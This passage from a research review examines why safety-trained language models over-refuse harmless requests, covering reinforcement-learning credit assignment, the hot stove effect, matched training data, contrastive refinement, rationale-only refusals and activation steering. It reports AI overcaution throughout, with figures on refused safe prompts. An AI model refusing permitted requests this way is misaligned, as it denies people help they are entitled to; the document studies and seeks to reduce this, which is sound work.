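PPO can behave differently because some implementations, including the one used in *C³* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026), rescale the advantages across a whole batch. If one response in a batch of 1,000 is penalised and the rest score the same, the same formula gives it an advantage of $-\sqrt{999}$, or about −32. Other differences in score would shrink this figure in real batches, and PPO limits how far one batch can move the probability of a response. Still, rescaling by batch can give a penalty that is rare across requests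 an unusually large update.

A larger update does not favour one cue over another. In the earlier toy model with two weights, let $m$ of the $G$ responses be unpenalised refusals and the rest penalised answers, and let $P$ be the probability of refusal. A refusal moves the weight on any feature present in the request by $(1-P)$ per unit of advantage, and an answer moves it by $-P$. Over the whole group, the weight moves by

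$$m\,A^+(1-P) + (G-m)\,A^-(-P) = \sqrt{m(G-m)}$$

The weights for harmful intent and for the word "kill" change by the same amount, because all the responses answer the same request, which contains both. With one penalised answer and seven refusals, each weight moves by 2.65. Normalisation changes how fast the two weights grow, but it cannot make one grow faster than the other.

The formula also shows that a rare penalty may not teach refusal. If all eight responses are answers and one is penalised for a dangerous detail, the eight advantages sum to zero and the refusal weights don't change. The model learns to answer more like the other seven. Refusal becomes more likely only if some of the sampled responses are refusals and score better than the answers.

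### Late feedback in agents

The best-known examples of delay causing superstitions in machines are from 2019, when researchers trained five agents separately on a small game called Invest. In the game, described in *Superstition in the Network*, an agent could give coins to three bankers. The green banker turned 3 coins into 5 after 30 time steps, the red turned 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue turned 5 into 10 after 90. All three investments were profitable, but each began with an immediate loss.

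During training, the agents first stopped using the blue banker, which had the longest delay, then the red, and finally the green, which had the shortest. Later they learned to use the green banker again and to wait for the payout in a far corner. Some chose the top corner and others the bottom, which suggests coincidence. But walking to the corner took about as long as the payout took, so the researchers also suggest that the agents used the walk to time their return.

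The way the agents treated the other bankers resembles over-refusal more closely than their waiting does. They never learned to go back to the red banker, although it offered the best overall return. They learned from an immediate loss to avoid a useful action, and the compensating reward came too late to correct this.

Current language models learn with different algorithms, but whole-task feedback still credits the wrong steps. Jian and colleagues studied a Qwen3-8B agent that answered questions by searching a text collection, and flagged its invalid tool calls and repeated searches. PPO had given a positive advantage to 29% of the tokens in the flagged passages (18,460 of 63,511). The agent still made fewer of these mistakes as PPO training went on, but they did not decline consistently under GDPO, a relative of GRPO.

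These errors gave credit to bad steps. Over-refusal would require the opposite error, penalizing harmless steps, which Jian and colleagues did not count. GRPO penalizes harmless steps by design, as in the earlier example of an agent that becomes less likely to read calendars after being penalized for deleting somebody's files.

Jian and colleagues corrected the misplaced positive advantages by reversing them in proportion to the agent's confidence in each action. Average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose from 47.8% to 50.2% under PPO and from 48.4% to 49.2% under GDPO. About two thirds of the PPO gain came from a single set. Using the same information as rewards for each turn or for the whole task did not consistently help, which suggests that the placement of the feedback mattered more than its amount.

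In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent diagnose its own mistakes by naming the type and step of each one and quoting the text. A program checked the quotations. The researchers used the results of many attempts to estimate how harmful each type of mistake was, and placed larger penalties on steps with more harmful ones. To test the placement, they had a separate language model mark the decisive error in each failed attempt. The method's average score for ranking that step was 0.494, where 1 means always ranking it first, compared with 0.266 for a random ranking.

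The gains were largest on long tasks. In simulated household tasks of up to 30 steps, a 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 91% of the time with this method and 72% with GRPO from the same starting point. On search questions, which take fewer steps, the method scored 43.8%, slightly below GRPO's 45.7%. We would expect this pattern if delay causes credit to go to the wrong actions, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

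*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) found that delay could prevent learning altogether. The experiment trained agents on Crafter, a game of gathering materials and making tools, with a single reward at the end of games capped at 150, 300, 500 or 1,000 steps. Agents trained with PPO stayed close to random play at every length. Agents did much better when Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the earlier events that explained the outcome and the researchers moved the reward to those events. At 1,000 steps, these agents scored about twice as much as agents trained with a rival method of dividing credit, while at 150 steps the two were close. Longer games also leave more time to earn rewards, so the comparison does not isolate delay completely.

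Delay often weakens learning without creating a strong false habit, because chance errors tend to cancel. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task, and one fails because of a harmful step. If all eight attempts include reading a calendar, the advantages on that step add up to zero. If each attempt has a 50% chance of including it, regardless of the outcome, the net push on it is random, typically about 1.4 in either direction. The harmful step gets −2.65. After 100 such groups, the random pushes typically add up to about 14, while the pushes against the harmful step add up to 265.

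Whole-task penalties can therefore discourage a harmless step for a long time in two cases. First, there may be too few failures for chance associations between the step and the penalty to average out. In this case, rarity and delay would make each other's effects worse. Second, the harmless step may regularly come before the harmful one, as when an agent always reads a calendar before deleting files. More failures of the same kind would not correct this second error.

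### The hot stove effect

A learner that avoids something may never find out that it is harmless. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either. The bias arises because a learner keeps choosing an option it overrates and soon corrects the mistake, but stops choosing an option it underrates and so learns nothing more about it.

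Suppose that a grader mistakenly penalises 10% of good answers to some kind of question, and that a learner gives up after its first penalty. The chance that it has given up within ten answers is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

even though answering was right every time. A language model does not give up after one penalty, but it need not do so for the bias to appear. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains when a learner merely chooses the disliked option less often.

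Denrell and March found that learners become more willing to try risky and new options when they adapt more slowly or less precisely, but they also persist longer with options that really are bad. This persistence does less harm when a language model is in training than it would for a person or a company, because a harmful answer goes only to the reward model. A developer can therefore let the model explore a good deal, for instance by sampling responses with more randomness.

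The standard hot stove effect starts with an unlucky experience. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, showed that a similar trap can develop without bad luck when a learner pays attention to too few features. They asked 101 people to play beekeepers who could harvest honey from a hive or avoid it. The bees varied in four features, such as stripes or spots and single or double wings. Only the quarter of varieties with a particular combination of two features were dangerous. Harvesting from friendly bees earned two cents, a sting cost ten, and avoiding the hive earned nothing.

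In one condition, as in ordinary life, people who avoided a hive learned nothing about its bees. In the other, they found out what would have happened if they had harvested it. After 64 rounds, everyone took a test without feedback. People who had learned only from the hives they tried made the correct choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the others. They were also more likely to follow a rule based on a single feature, such as avoiding all striped bees, and so passed up friendly hives. The groups' average points did not differ significantly, partly because a few people in the fully informed condition harvested almost everything and were stung often.

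The same rule applies to over-refusal if "kill" is one feature and a human victim is the other. Only the combination is dangerous, but a model that attends to the word alone will also refuse to explain how to kill a process. It will then miss the reward that would correct this mistake, just as the pigeon did when it stopped pecking under the blue light.

Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a standard model of how people learn categories. When feedback depended on the simulated learner's choices, the learner developed a lasting bias against some of the good options. It developed no bias when feedback was equally rare but came on randomly chosen trials, so in these simulations scarce feedback led to bias only when the learner's own avoidance determined when feedback came. The bias also disappeared when the researchers stopped the learner from changing how much attention it gave each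 feature.

This result suggests a change to the superstition hypothesis, since having few penalties overall may matter less than having no feedback on the answers a model has stopped giving. Methods that learn from a fixed set of responses should be less prone to this problem than reinforcement learning on the model's own samples. Direct preference optimisation, for example, can train on a pair that contrasts a helpful answer with a refusal even if the model would never have written the answer.

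Hiding a random feature on a quarter of the simulated trials made the learner less dependent on any one feature. Hiding features made its decisions worse after four rounds of training, because it had less information, but better after 20. The equivalent remedy for a language model would be to blank out words such as "kill" in some training requests.

### When every sample is a refusal

A model still gets feedback when it refuses, because the refusal is scored. But GRPO only compares responses to the same request, so eight refusals with the same score produce no update, however low that score is.

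If the model answers a request with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one answer is $1-(1-q)^8$. How long the model takes to recover also depends on how often it answers. Under the plain policy gradient, with one weight and a helpful answer that scores one point more than a refusal, the log-odds of refusal $z$ fall at the rate $P(1-P)$. The training needed to bring the refusal rate from a starting value $z_0$ down to 50% is then

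$$T = \int_0^{z_0} \frac{dz}{P(1-P)} = 2z_0 + e^{z_0} - e^{-z_0}$$

in units of one over the learning rate.

| Refusal rate | Groups of eight with at least one answer | Training needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0 |
| 90% | 57.0% | 13 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 108 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 1,013 |

A request that the model refuses 99.9% of the time takes nearly ten times as much training to correct as one it refuses 99% of the time, even though a user would hardly notice the difference. GRPO partly compensates, because one helpful answer among seven refusals gets an advantage of +2.65. But at a refusal rate of 99%, helpful answers are so rare that the average update per group is about an eighteenth of its size at 50%.

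The calculation treats each request as isolated. In a real model, rewards for answering similar requests would also make refusal less likely, so the model can start answering a request it had been stuck refusing. The calculation also assumes that all refusals score the same. A learned reward model will usually give them slightly different scores, and GRPO's normalisation enlarges small differences. If one refusal out of eight scores 0.12 because it includes an explanation, and the others score 0.10, its advantage is again +2.65. The model then learns to refuse more politely or informatively. If the reward rises gradually with helpfulness, the model might move on to partial answers and eventually to full ones.

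Groups without contrast are common. In preliminary runs on household tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that 59–64% of groups were all successes or all failures. Their method gave usable feedback in 95% of groups, compared with 41% under GRPO, because it could distinguish attempts with the same outcome by their mistakes.

The closest parallel to refusal is a model's choice between speaking and staying silent in a group conversation. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to make this choice in conversations where speaking was right about 13% of the time. On a score that gives equal weight to moments to speak and moments to stay silent, the model got 0.536 before reinforcement learning and 0.520 or 0.549 afterwards, depending on the reward. These differences are no larger than those between repeated runs. Mendi and Bent attribute the lack of improvement to groups in which all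 the attempts made the same wrong choice.

That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. When the researchers made the attempts more varied and increased the usable feedback by an estimated five to ten times, performance levelled off at the same point. After training with a reward for accuracy, the model missed 40% of the moments when it should have spoken, down from 58%, but wrongly interrupted 33% of the time, up from 23%. Reinforcement learning had lowered its threshold for speaking but hardly changed its ability to rank moments when it should speak above moments when it should stay silent.

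Mendi and Bent suggest using a learned value function or a baseline averaged over many prompts. With an averaged baseline, eight identical refusals of a harmless request could all score below the baseline, so the update would make refusing less likely. However, it would not reinforce a good answer, because none was sampled.

A refusal can also persist because training keeps renewing it. Chen and colleagues studied harmless requests that three models over-refused during safety fine-tuning. For 70–84% of these requests, the part of each update associated with refusal pulled the request towards refusal by more than the rest of the update could offset. This share showed no downward trend over five passes through the data. The pull came from imitating refusals, so it did not require penalties or a lack of exploration.

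### Making the model explore

Cai and colleagues used a small amount of imitation to overcome the same obstacle in mathematics. They sampled each training problem 256 times to find those that a model could not solve. (Similarly, a model that refuses a request 256 times in a row probably answers it less than 1.2% of the time.) In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on between 20 and 43 worked solutions from a stronger model and then returned to reinforcement learning. After the third round, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could solve 77 of 113 problems that it had never solved before. A model should need less help to answer a harmless question about Python than to solve a competition problem, because it is usually already capable of answering.

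When safety training uses only harmful prompts, the model's responses can become too similar to provide a useful training signal. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes early runs with only harmful prompts where the reward soon stopped rising and the responses became very short. Adding harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness gave a better balance between safety and compliance.

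Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, encouraged exploration in the model's reasoning. They first gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and found that the models rarely explored unsafe possibilities in their written reasoning. When they did, their final answers tended to be unsafe too. Kim and Kumar argue that such reasoning often only confirms a decision the model has already made, and that a model would judge ambiguous requests better if it worked through the unsafe interpretation before replying.

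Their method rewards a 1.5-billion-parameter model for harmful content in its reasoning, up to a limit of 0.3, and for safety in its final answer. On harmless prompts, it rewards helpfulness. When the researchers added the first two rewards together and applied the sum to the whole response, the reasoning became more and more harmful, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. When they excluded responses whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, even though the reward favored harmful reasoning. Training became stable only after they calculated separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer.

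Kim and Kumar combined resistance to attacks and compliance on XSTest, FalseReject and a third set of harmless prompts into a single score. The model scored 0.892 when training rewarded only the safety of the answer, 0.910 when training added the two rewards together, and 0.930 when it applied each reward to its own part of the response. The rise from 0.910 to 0.930 is the most direct evidence so far that placing feedback more precisely can improve the balance between safety and over-refusal. But the gain is small, and the combined score doesn't show how much of it came from refusing fewer harmless requests.

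## Does training on the harmless cue remove the refusals?

Kim and Kumar changed how training scores a response, but not the requests. If harmless cues cause over-refusal, changing the requests should also reduce it. A model trained to answer harmless requests that contain the cues should refuse less than one trained on ordinary harmless requests, because only the first model's training pairs the cues with answers instead of refusals.

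The caution view predicts that any data rewarding helpful answers will make the model less cautious, so it will refuse fewer harmful requests too. The cue view predicts that matched data will work better than other data, and so does the similarity view, since helpful answers should spread most readily to requests like the ones in training. If matched data does work better, that is evidence against caution as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether the model is responding to a single cue or to overall resemblance.

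In the most direct comparison, matched data works much better than ordinary data, partly because it makes the model less cautious. However, rewriting the training answers but not the requests also removes many refusals, which the cue view does not predict.

### A few hundred matched requests against 22,000 ordinary ones

Xue and colleagues paired each of their refusal triggers, the harmless parts of harmful training requests, with a helpful answer to make 248 training examples. For comparison, they used about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They trained an unrestricted version of Llama 3 8B on the same harmful requests combined with one set or the other. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, and others used PPO with a rule-based reward that checked whether a response was harmful.

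The table gives the main results. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones in the same format, Koala contains ordinary conversation, and SorryBench has 450 harmful requests.

| | Before training | PPO, ordinary data | PPO, matched data | Supervised, ordinary data | Supervised, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless JailbreakBench refused | 10% | 67% | 18% | 96% | 56% |
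| OR-Bench-Hard refused | 17% | 98% | 57% | 99.8% | 59% |
| Koala refused | 5% | 7% | 4% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths refused | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful SorryBench answered | 86% | 8% | 25% | 1% | 8% |

Matched data reduced refusals of harmless JailbreakBench requests from 67% to 18% under reinforcement learning. It also made the model less safe, raising its compliance with harmful SorryBench requests from 8% to 25%.

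The supervised comparison probably overstates the benefit of the matched data. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions should not refuse 96% of school maths problems, so something in that run seems to have gone wrong. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, models trained on a similar mixture still answered at least two thirds of XSTest's safe prompts. The reinforcement learning runs are a fairer test. In those runs, ordinary data kept the model answering maths problems and nearly all Koala prompts, but the model still refused most requests that resembled harmful ones.

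The type of data mattered as well as the amount. In a further experiment, Xue and colleagues replaced the triggers in the supervised training data with looser rewordings. When a rewording could drop one object or action, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%. When it could drop any number, they rose to 60%, slightly more than with ordinary data. The model also answered 3–4% of harmful SorryBench requests, down from 8%.

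Surprisingly, such a small change to the triggers affected Koala, whose requests have little in common with burglary or fraud. If the matched data had only neutralised particular cues, the improvement should have been limited to requests containing them. A likelier explanation is that pairing every harmful request with a similar harmless one leaves harm as the only feature that predicts refusal. In the earlier toy model, harmless "kill" requests likewise moved the weight from the word to harmful intent.

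Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before safety training, but their tables show this in only two of 20 comparisons, which cover five sets of harmless requests in each of four training settings. Those two were Koala under reinforcement learning and the harmless JailbreakBench requests in a supervised run on Llama 2. Refusals matched the starting level in two other comparisons and exceeded it in the remaining 16. The researchers counted refusals by phrase matching, which can misclassify answers.

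### Better judgement or less caution?

We can calculate discrimination, $d'$, and the criterion, $c$, on JailbreakBench because its harmful and harmless requests have the same format. After training with ordinary data, the model refused all 100 harmful requests, so the table uses 99.5% instead of 100% to keep both values finite.

| Training | Harmless data | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
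|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Llama 3 | Ordinary | 100% | 67% | 2.14 | −1.51 |
| PPO, Llama 3 | Matched | 95% | 18% | 2.56 | −0.37 |
| Supervised, Llama 3 | Ordinary | 100% | 96% | 0.83 | −2.16 |
| Supervised, Llama 3 | Matched | 97% | 56% | 1.73 | −1.02 |
| Supervised, Qwen2.5 | Ordinary | 100% | 90% | 1.29 | −1.93 |
| Supervised, Qwen2.5 | Matched | 99% | 75% | 1.65 | −1.50 |

In all three comparisons, matched data made the model less cautious and better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the relative size of the two effects varied. If the model trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary data had kept its $d'$ of 2.14 and only become less cautious, until it refused 95% of harmful requests, it would have refused about 31% of harmless ones. Reduced caution therefore accounts for about 36 of the 49 percentage points by which refusals of harmless requests fell, and better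 discrimination accounts for the other 13. In the supervised Llama 3 runs, reduced caution accounts for only about 11 of the 40 points.

The gain in discrimination depends on treating a refusal rate of 100% as 99.5%. If the true rate after reinforcement learning with ordinary data were 99.9%, $d'$ for ordinary data would be 2.65, slightly above the value for matched data. With the same change, the supervised Llama 3 runs would still show a gain, but Qwen2.5 would not.

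The larger test sets, SorryBench and OR-Bench-Hard, avoid this problem because the Llama 3 models refused less than 100% of the requests in each. After reinforcement learning with ordinary data, the model refused 92% of the harmful requests in SorryBench and 98% of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard, so $d'$ was −0.8. With matched data, the rates were 75% and 57%, and $d'$ was 0.5. The two sets come from different sources, so neither value means much by itself, but a rise of 1.3 is hard to attribute to lower caution. In the supervised runs, the rise was 1.9.

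Caution alone therefore cannot explain the improvement. Caution still matters in practice, because a developer who used the matched data would have to accept more harmful answers or add another safeguard.

### Pairs that differ in what the user wants

A stricter test uses harmful and harmless requests about the same subject, which a model cannot tell apart by topic. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They used a generator to turn each harmful training request into a harmful paraphrase for the model to refuse and a harmless counterpart for it to answer, both on a neighbouring topic.

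The test used 1,539 pairs generated in the same way from a separate, older collection of requests. Adding pairs to the training data cut refusals of the harmless halves from 32.9% to 4.2%, but refusals of the harmful halves only from 91.9% to 87.7%. These rates imply that $d'$ rose from 1.8 to 2.9 and $c$ moved from −0.5 to 0.3, so the model became less cautious and much better at judging what the user wanted.

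This is the best evidence so far that contrasting requests improve discrimination. However, López-Ávila and colleagues trained with only one random seed, and they acknowledge that their training sets were not perfectly matched. Training also rewarded copying a refusal for harmful requests but, unusually, penalised any departure from the original model's behaviour for harmless ones. The original model rarely refused anything, so the harmless examples may have limited the spread of refusal without teaching the model much about politics.

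Training without any harmless data shows the over-refusal that the pairs had to correct. In one such run, refusals of harmful political requests rose from 9% to 85%, and unsafe responses on three broader benchmarks fell from 26% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. The harmful training requests were all about politics, but a link between refusal and political words could not have produced most of those refusals.

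The source of the helpful answers mattered too. López-Ávila and colleagues first used harmless requests with answers from an existing dataset, then replaced the answers with ones Qwen3-8B wrote itself. With this change, refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, or from 38 prompts to 13. Both versions took their requests from the same source, so the cues in the requests are unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps training on another model's answers changed Qwen3-8B more than necessary.

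The researchers also trained on nearly 12,000 harmless requests of 18 kinds that looked dangerous. This mainly reduced refusals of other requests that looked dangerous, while training on the political pairs mainly reduced refusals of harmless political requests. If this pattern holds up in better-matched experiments, each kind of harmless data mainly corrects refusals of the requests most similar to it, as both the cue view and the similarity view predict.

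### Separating the requests before teaching refusal

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes contrastive refinement, a training stage that comes before the model learns to refuse anything. The researchers took 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from another dataset, and trained the model to represent the two groups differently at a middle layer. They froze the later layers, and the stage took less than a minute. Ordinary safety training followed, with 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 refusals.

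The refinement stage uses a method called Circle loss. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the representations of prompts $i$ and $j$. With the researchers' settings, the loss for prompt $i$ is

$$\ell_i = \log\left(1 + \sum_{n} e^{16\,[s_{in}-0.25]_+^2}\;\sum_{p} e^{16\,[0.75-s_{ip}]_+^2}\right)$$

where $n$ runs over prompts from the other group, $p$ runs over prompts from the same group, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Lowering the loss pushes the groups apart until their similarity is below 0.25 and pulls each group together until its similarity is above 0.75. It concentrates on the most confusable pairs. A harmful and a harmless prompt with a similarity of 0.9 contribute a factor of about 860, while a pair at 0.3 contributes about 1.04.

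The researchers compared refinement with two simpler procedures, ordinary safety training alone and safety training with the 250 XSTest prompts from refinement added to it. XSTest is a poor test here because its prompts were used in training, but OKTest was new to the models.

| Model | OKTest answered: ordinary training | With XSTest prompts added | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75% | 76% | 86% |
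| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 85% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 87% | 92% |

Safety on harmful prompts stayed within two percentage points of ordinary training in the two larger models and rose from 72% to 81% in the smallest. But for Llama 3 8B, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 56% to 51%, and a judge preferred the refined model's answers to the ordinary version's only 46% of the time.

The weak results in the middle column are hard to explain on the cue view. Adding harmless requests with alarming words barely helped, and the models still refused 16–26% of the XSTest prompts they had trained on. One possible reason is that the training data contained four refusals for every XSTest prompt. As Cruz and colleagues' film-review experiments showed, some false associations take far more counterexamples to break than others. Another possible reason is that XSTest's safe prompts were written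 to contrast with its own unsafe prompts, not with the harmful requests in this training set. Xue and colleagues' triggers came from the harmful training requests, so they were far more likely to contain the right cues.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different mixture and got a different result. They gave each method the same 500 training examples, of which 200 were harmful, 200 were ordinary and 100 were harmless lookalikes. The lookalikes came from OR-Bench-Hard, XSTest and PHTest, another set of this kind. The tests included OKTest and CoCoNot, which were not used for training.

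| Model | Test set | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | Contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | OKTest | 64% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemma 7B | CoCoNot | 77% | 81% | 85% |
| Llama 2 7B | OKTest | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 2 7B | CoCoNot | 72% | 88% | 86% |
| Llama 2 13B | OKTest | 72% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 2 13B | CoCoNot | 68% | 85% | 82% |

Contrastive refinement beat plain fine-tuning overall only on Gemma, and it won seven of the 15 comparisons across three models and five test sets. It was also two to seven percentage points worse at handling harmful JailbreakBench requests safely. Chen and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had less reason to tune a rival carefully, and the true difference may be smaller. But nothing in their results suggests that a model needs a separate refinement stage.

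Plain fine-tuning worked much better here, with one lookalike for every two harmful requests, than it did with one for every four plus 20,000 ordinary instructions. The higher proportion of lookalikes may explain the difference. But the 200 ordinary examples could also have contributed, since Chen and colleagues did not report a run without the lookalikes. They also started from finished chat models instead of base models.

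Their own method combines a contrastive loss with a change to the gradients. They found that the gradients from harmful requests mostly lie along a few shared directions, perhaps because refusals repeat the same wording. They stored the ten strongest directions in a matrix $V$ and removed those components from the gradient $g$ of each lookalike request:

$$\tilde g = g - VV^\top g$$

For a small step of size $\eta$, the modified gradient lowers the loss on the lookalike by about $\eta\lVert \tilde g\rVert^2$, which is at most the $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2$ from an unmodified step. So it is not obvious why the change should help. Perhaps the model then learns its helpful answers through parameters that training on the harmful requests does not keep moving back towards refusal. On OKTest, the gradient change alone raised Llama 2 7B's compliance from 92% to 94%, and the full method raised it to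 97%.

Chen and colleagues also varied which layers they trained. With the full method, training the middle third of Llama 2 7B raised compliance on OKTest to 97%, while training only the last ten layers raised it to 81%. In a plot of the model's representations, harmful requests and lookalikes were distinguishable at layer 13 and overlapped more in later layers. The model seems to have information that distinguishes the two but to use it less later on. That fits Killeen's point that a learner can tell two situations apart and still respond to both the same way. However, a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in the full representation.

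### Leaving the refusal out of the training answers

Rationale-only training keeps the reasons for each refusal and drops the stock statement before them, as in the experiments with Llama 3.1 8B described earlier. The requests and the learning algorithm stay the same. *Refuse without Refusal* tested this on four base models, adding 1,024 ordinary instructions to the 256 harmful requests. The copies of each model differed only in whether the training answers to harmful requests contained the statement, the reasons or both.

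The table shows how many of XSTest's safe prompts each model answered.

| Model | Statement and reasons | Statement only | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 48% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 56% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44% | 50% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 31% | 65% |

Leaving out the statement raised compliance by 24 to 32 percentage points compared with the full refusal. No version of any model complied with more than 6% of requests in two harmful test sets. On four harder safety benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 20% of requests after training on reasons only and 21% after training on full refusals. The same ordering appeared in models with 70 billion and 72 billion parameters.

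The earlier calculation, in which Llama 3.1 8B's $d'$ rose from 1.8 to 2.6, used harmful requests from AdvBench. On a second set, MaliciousInstruct, the model trained on reasons complied with 6% of harmful requests, compared with 2% on AdvBench, and $d'$ rose only to 2.1. On AdvBench, $c$ also rose, from −1.2 to −0.8, so the improvement came from both better discrimination and lower caution, as it did with Xue and colleagues' matched data.

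This result does not fit a simple version of the cue view. Every copy was trained on the same harmful requests, with no additional harmless requests that used the same alarming words, so a word like "shoot" predicted danger equally well in every run. The wording of the answers still strongly affected how far refusal spread, so missing contrast cannot be the whole explanation.

Repetition of the stock statement seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers replaced it with 15 differently worded refusals, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance on XSTest rose from 39% to 55%. This supports the earlier suggestion that refusals spread further when they all open with the same words. But compliance was still below the 71% achieved with reasons alone, so the content of the statement probably matters too.

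Answer length does not explain the gap. When the researchers cut the reasons to one sentence, making the answers about as long as the bare statements, all four models still complied much more often after training on the reasons than after training on the statements. Asking the models to think step by step before answering did not close the gap either.

The content of the reasons also mattered. Some named the requested action, for example by explaining that counterfeiting money is illegal, while others referred only to "this kind of behavior". Llama 3.1 8B answered 80% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on the specific reasons and 66% after training on the vague ones. A specific reason may help with credit assignment because it names the harmful part of the request.

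The effect appeared even without training. The researchers put five example exchanges into the context of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, two of them about harmful requests. The model answered 81% of XSTest's safe prompts when the replies in those two examples gave only reasons, and 52% when they also contained stock refusals. The model's parameters did not change, so penalties and gradients cannot have caused the difference. The model seems to have picked up a pattern of answering from the two examples.

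All these results come from imitation learning. They show that a developer can reduce over-refusal by editing the supervised data, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own answers and could return to a stock refusal if the reward favoured one.

### Adjusting the model while it runs

Steering changes a model's activations as it answers, without changing its training data or parameters. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, compared five steering methods in four chat models. Each method learned a direction from 256 examples, including harmless requests from PHTest that look harmful. Four of the methods add a multiple of that direction to the model's activations for every request.

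The fifth is meant to separate mistaken refusals from justified ones. It computes a vector $f$ from harmless requests to lookalikes and a vector $t$ from harmless requests to harmful ones. It then removes the component of $f$ along $t$, using the same formula that Arditi and colleagues used to erase a direction from activations. Erasing what remains of $f$ from the model's activations should reduce refusals of lookalikes while leaving the signal for real harm intact.

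On OR-Bench-Hard, which was not part of the training data, Llama 8B's compliance was 43% before steering and between 22% and 100% afterwards, depending on the method. The fifth method reached 100%, while the share of harmful requests handled safely fell only from 97% to 94%. In Qwen 7B, four of the five methods raised compliance from 52% to between 86% and 90%, while safety changed by no more than five percentage points. Goyal and Daumé also found that steering can weaken a model's resistance to deliberate misuse, even when the method is designed to preserve justified refusals.

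The fifth method did much worse when other researchers tested it. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, it lowered a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B's compliance on OR-Bench-Hard from 59% to 53%, and a judge preferred the steered Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the unsteered model's only 36% of the time. The researchers suggest that steering depends on a clean separation between the representations of lookalikes and harmful requests. When they sorted XSTest's prompts into two clusters by their activations, the clusters matched the true labels at most 76% of the time.

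In the one study that combined the approaches, better training answers helped more than steering. Llama 3.1 8B answered 71% of XSTest's safe prompts after rationale-only training without steering, but only 52% after training on full refusals with a steering method called SCANS. With rationale-only training and SCANS together, it answered 74%.

Successful steering shows that a model's representations contain a removable component that contributes to mistaken refusals. It is weak evidence about how training produced that component, because a superstition, an overcautious reward, or refusals spreading from similar requests could each produce one.

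### How to check that a fix has worked

A fix can look successful because the model has memorised exceptions. Suppose half the harmful training requests contain "kill" and the other half "shoot", and the model's refusals depend on harmful intent and these two words. Under the rules of the earlier toy model, intent reaches a weight of 4 and each word a weight of 2, so the model refuses 27% of harmless requests containing either word. Adding harmless "kill" requests to training would reduce refusals of such requests to 5%, but refusals of harmless "shoot" requests would stay at 27% or rise, because training would still include no harmless requests with that word.

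A sound test therefore includes cues that are absent from the corrective data. Chen and colleagues' gains on OKTest and CoCoNot are encouraging, but a new benchmark can still contain words from that data. A better test would be to remove every example containing "shoot" from the corrective data and then try harmless requests that use the word.

Contrasting examples can even make a model less accurate if they all change the same feature. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses classifiers trained on pairs of examples in which an edit reverses the correct label. Suppose two features, $r_1$ and $r_2$, matter, but the edits change only $r_1$. The classifier may then rely too much on $r_1$ and too little on $r_2$, and under some conditions it makes more errors than one trained without the edited examples. If every corrective pair replaced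 a human victim with a computer process, a model might learn to detect human victims but miss fraud.

Automatic rewriting may replace one misleading cue with another. When GPT-4o removed the harm from the request about the filing cabinet, it added the words "legally and securely". If it did this often, a model trained on the rewrites could learn to treat requests containing such words as safe. Only tests that include harmful requests would reveal this.

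The test therefore also needs harmful requests that contain the same cues as the harmless ones. If a fix lowers refusals of harmless "kill" requests from 50% to 5% and the model still refuses 95% of harmful ones, it has become better at telling them apart. If refusals of the harmful ones instead fall to 50%, $d'$ is still 1.6, and the model has only become less cautious about the word. López-Ávila and colleagues' pairs come closest to this, although they share a topic and not necessarily a word.

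Finally, researchers need to train several copies of the model with different random seeds. A refusal rate of 18% on 100 prompts has a standard error of nearly four percentage points even for a fixed model, and differences between training runs add to that. Many of the gaps between contrastive refinement and plain fine-tuning are no larger than this error.

Training copies of the model with several different seeds would also show whether a fix works on chance cues, which should differ between the copies. Hand-written contrast prompts would tend to miss these cues, because their writers could not know which harmless features happened to accompany the penalties. Xue and colleagues' method might catch them, because it removes only the harm from a harmful request and keeps the rest, including an irrelevant "good morning".
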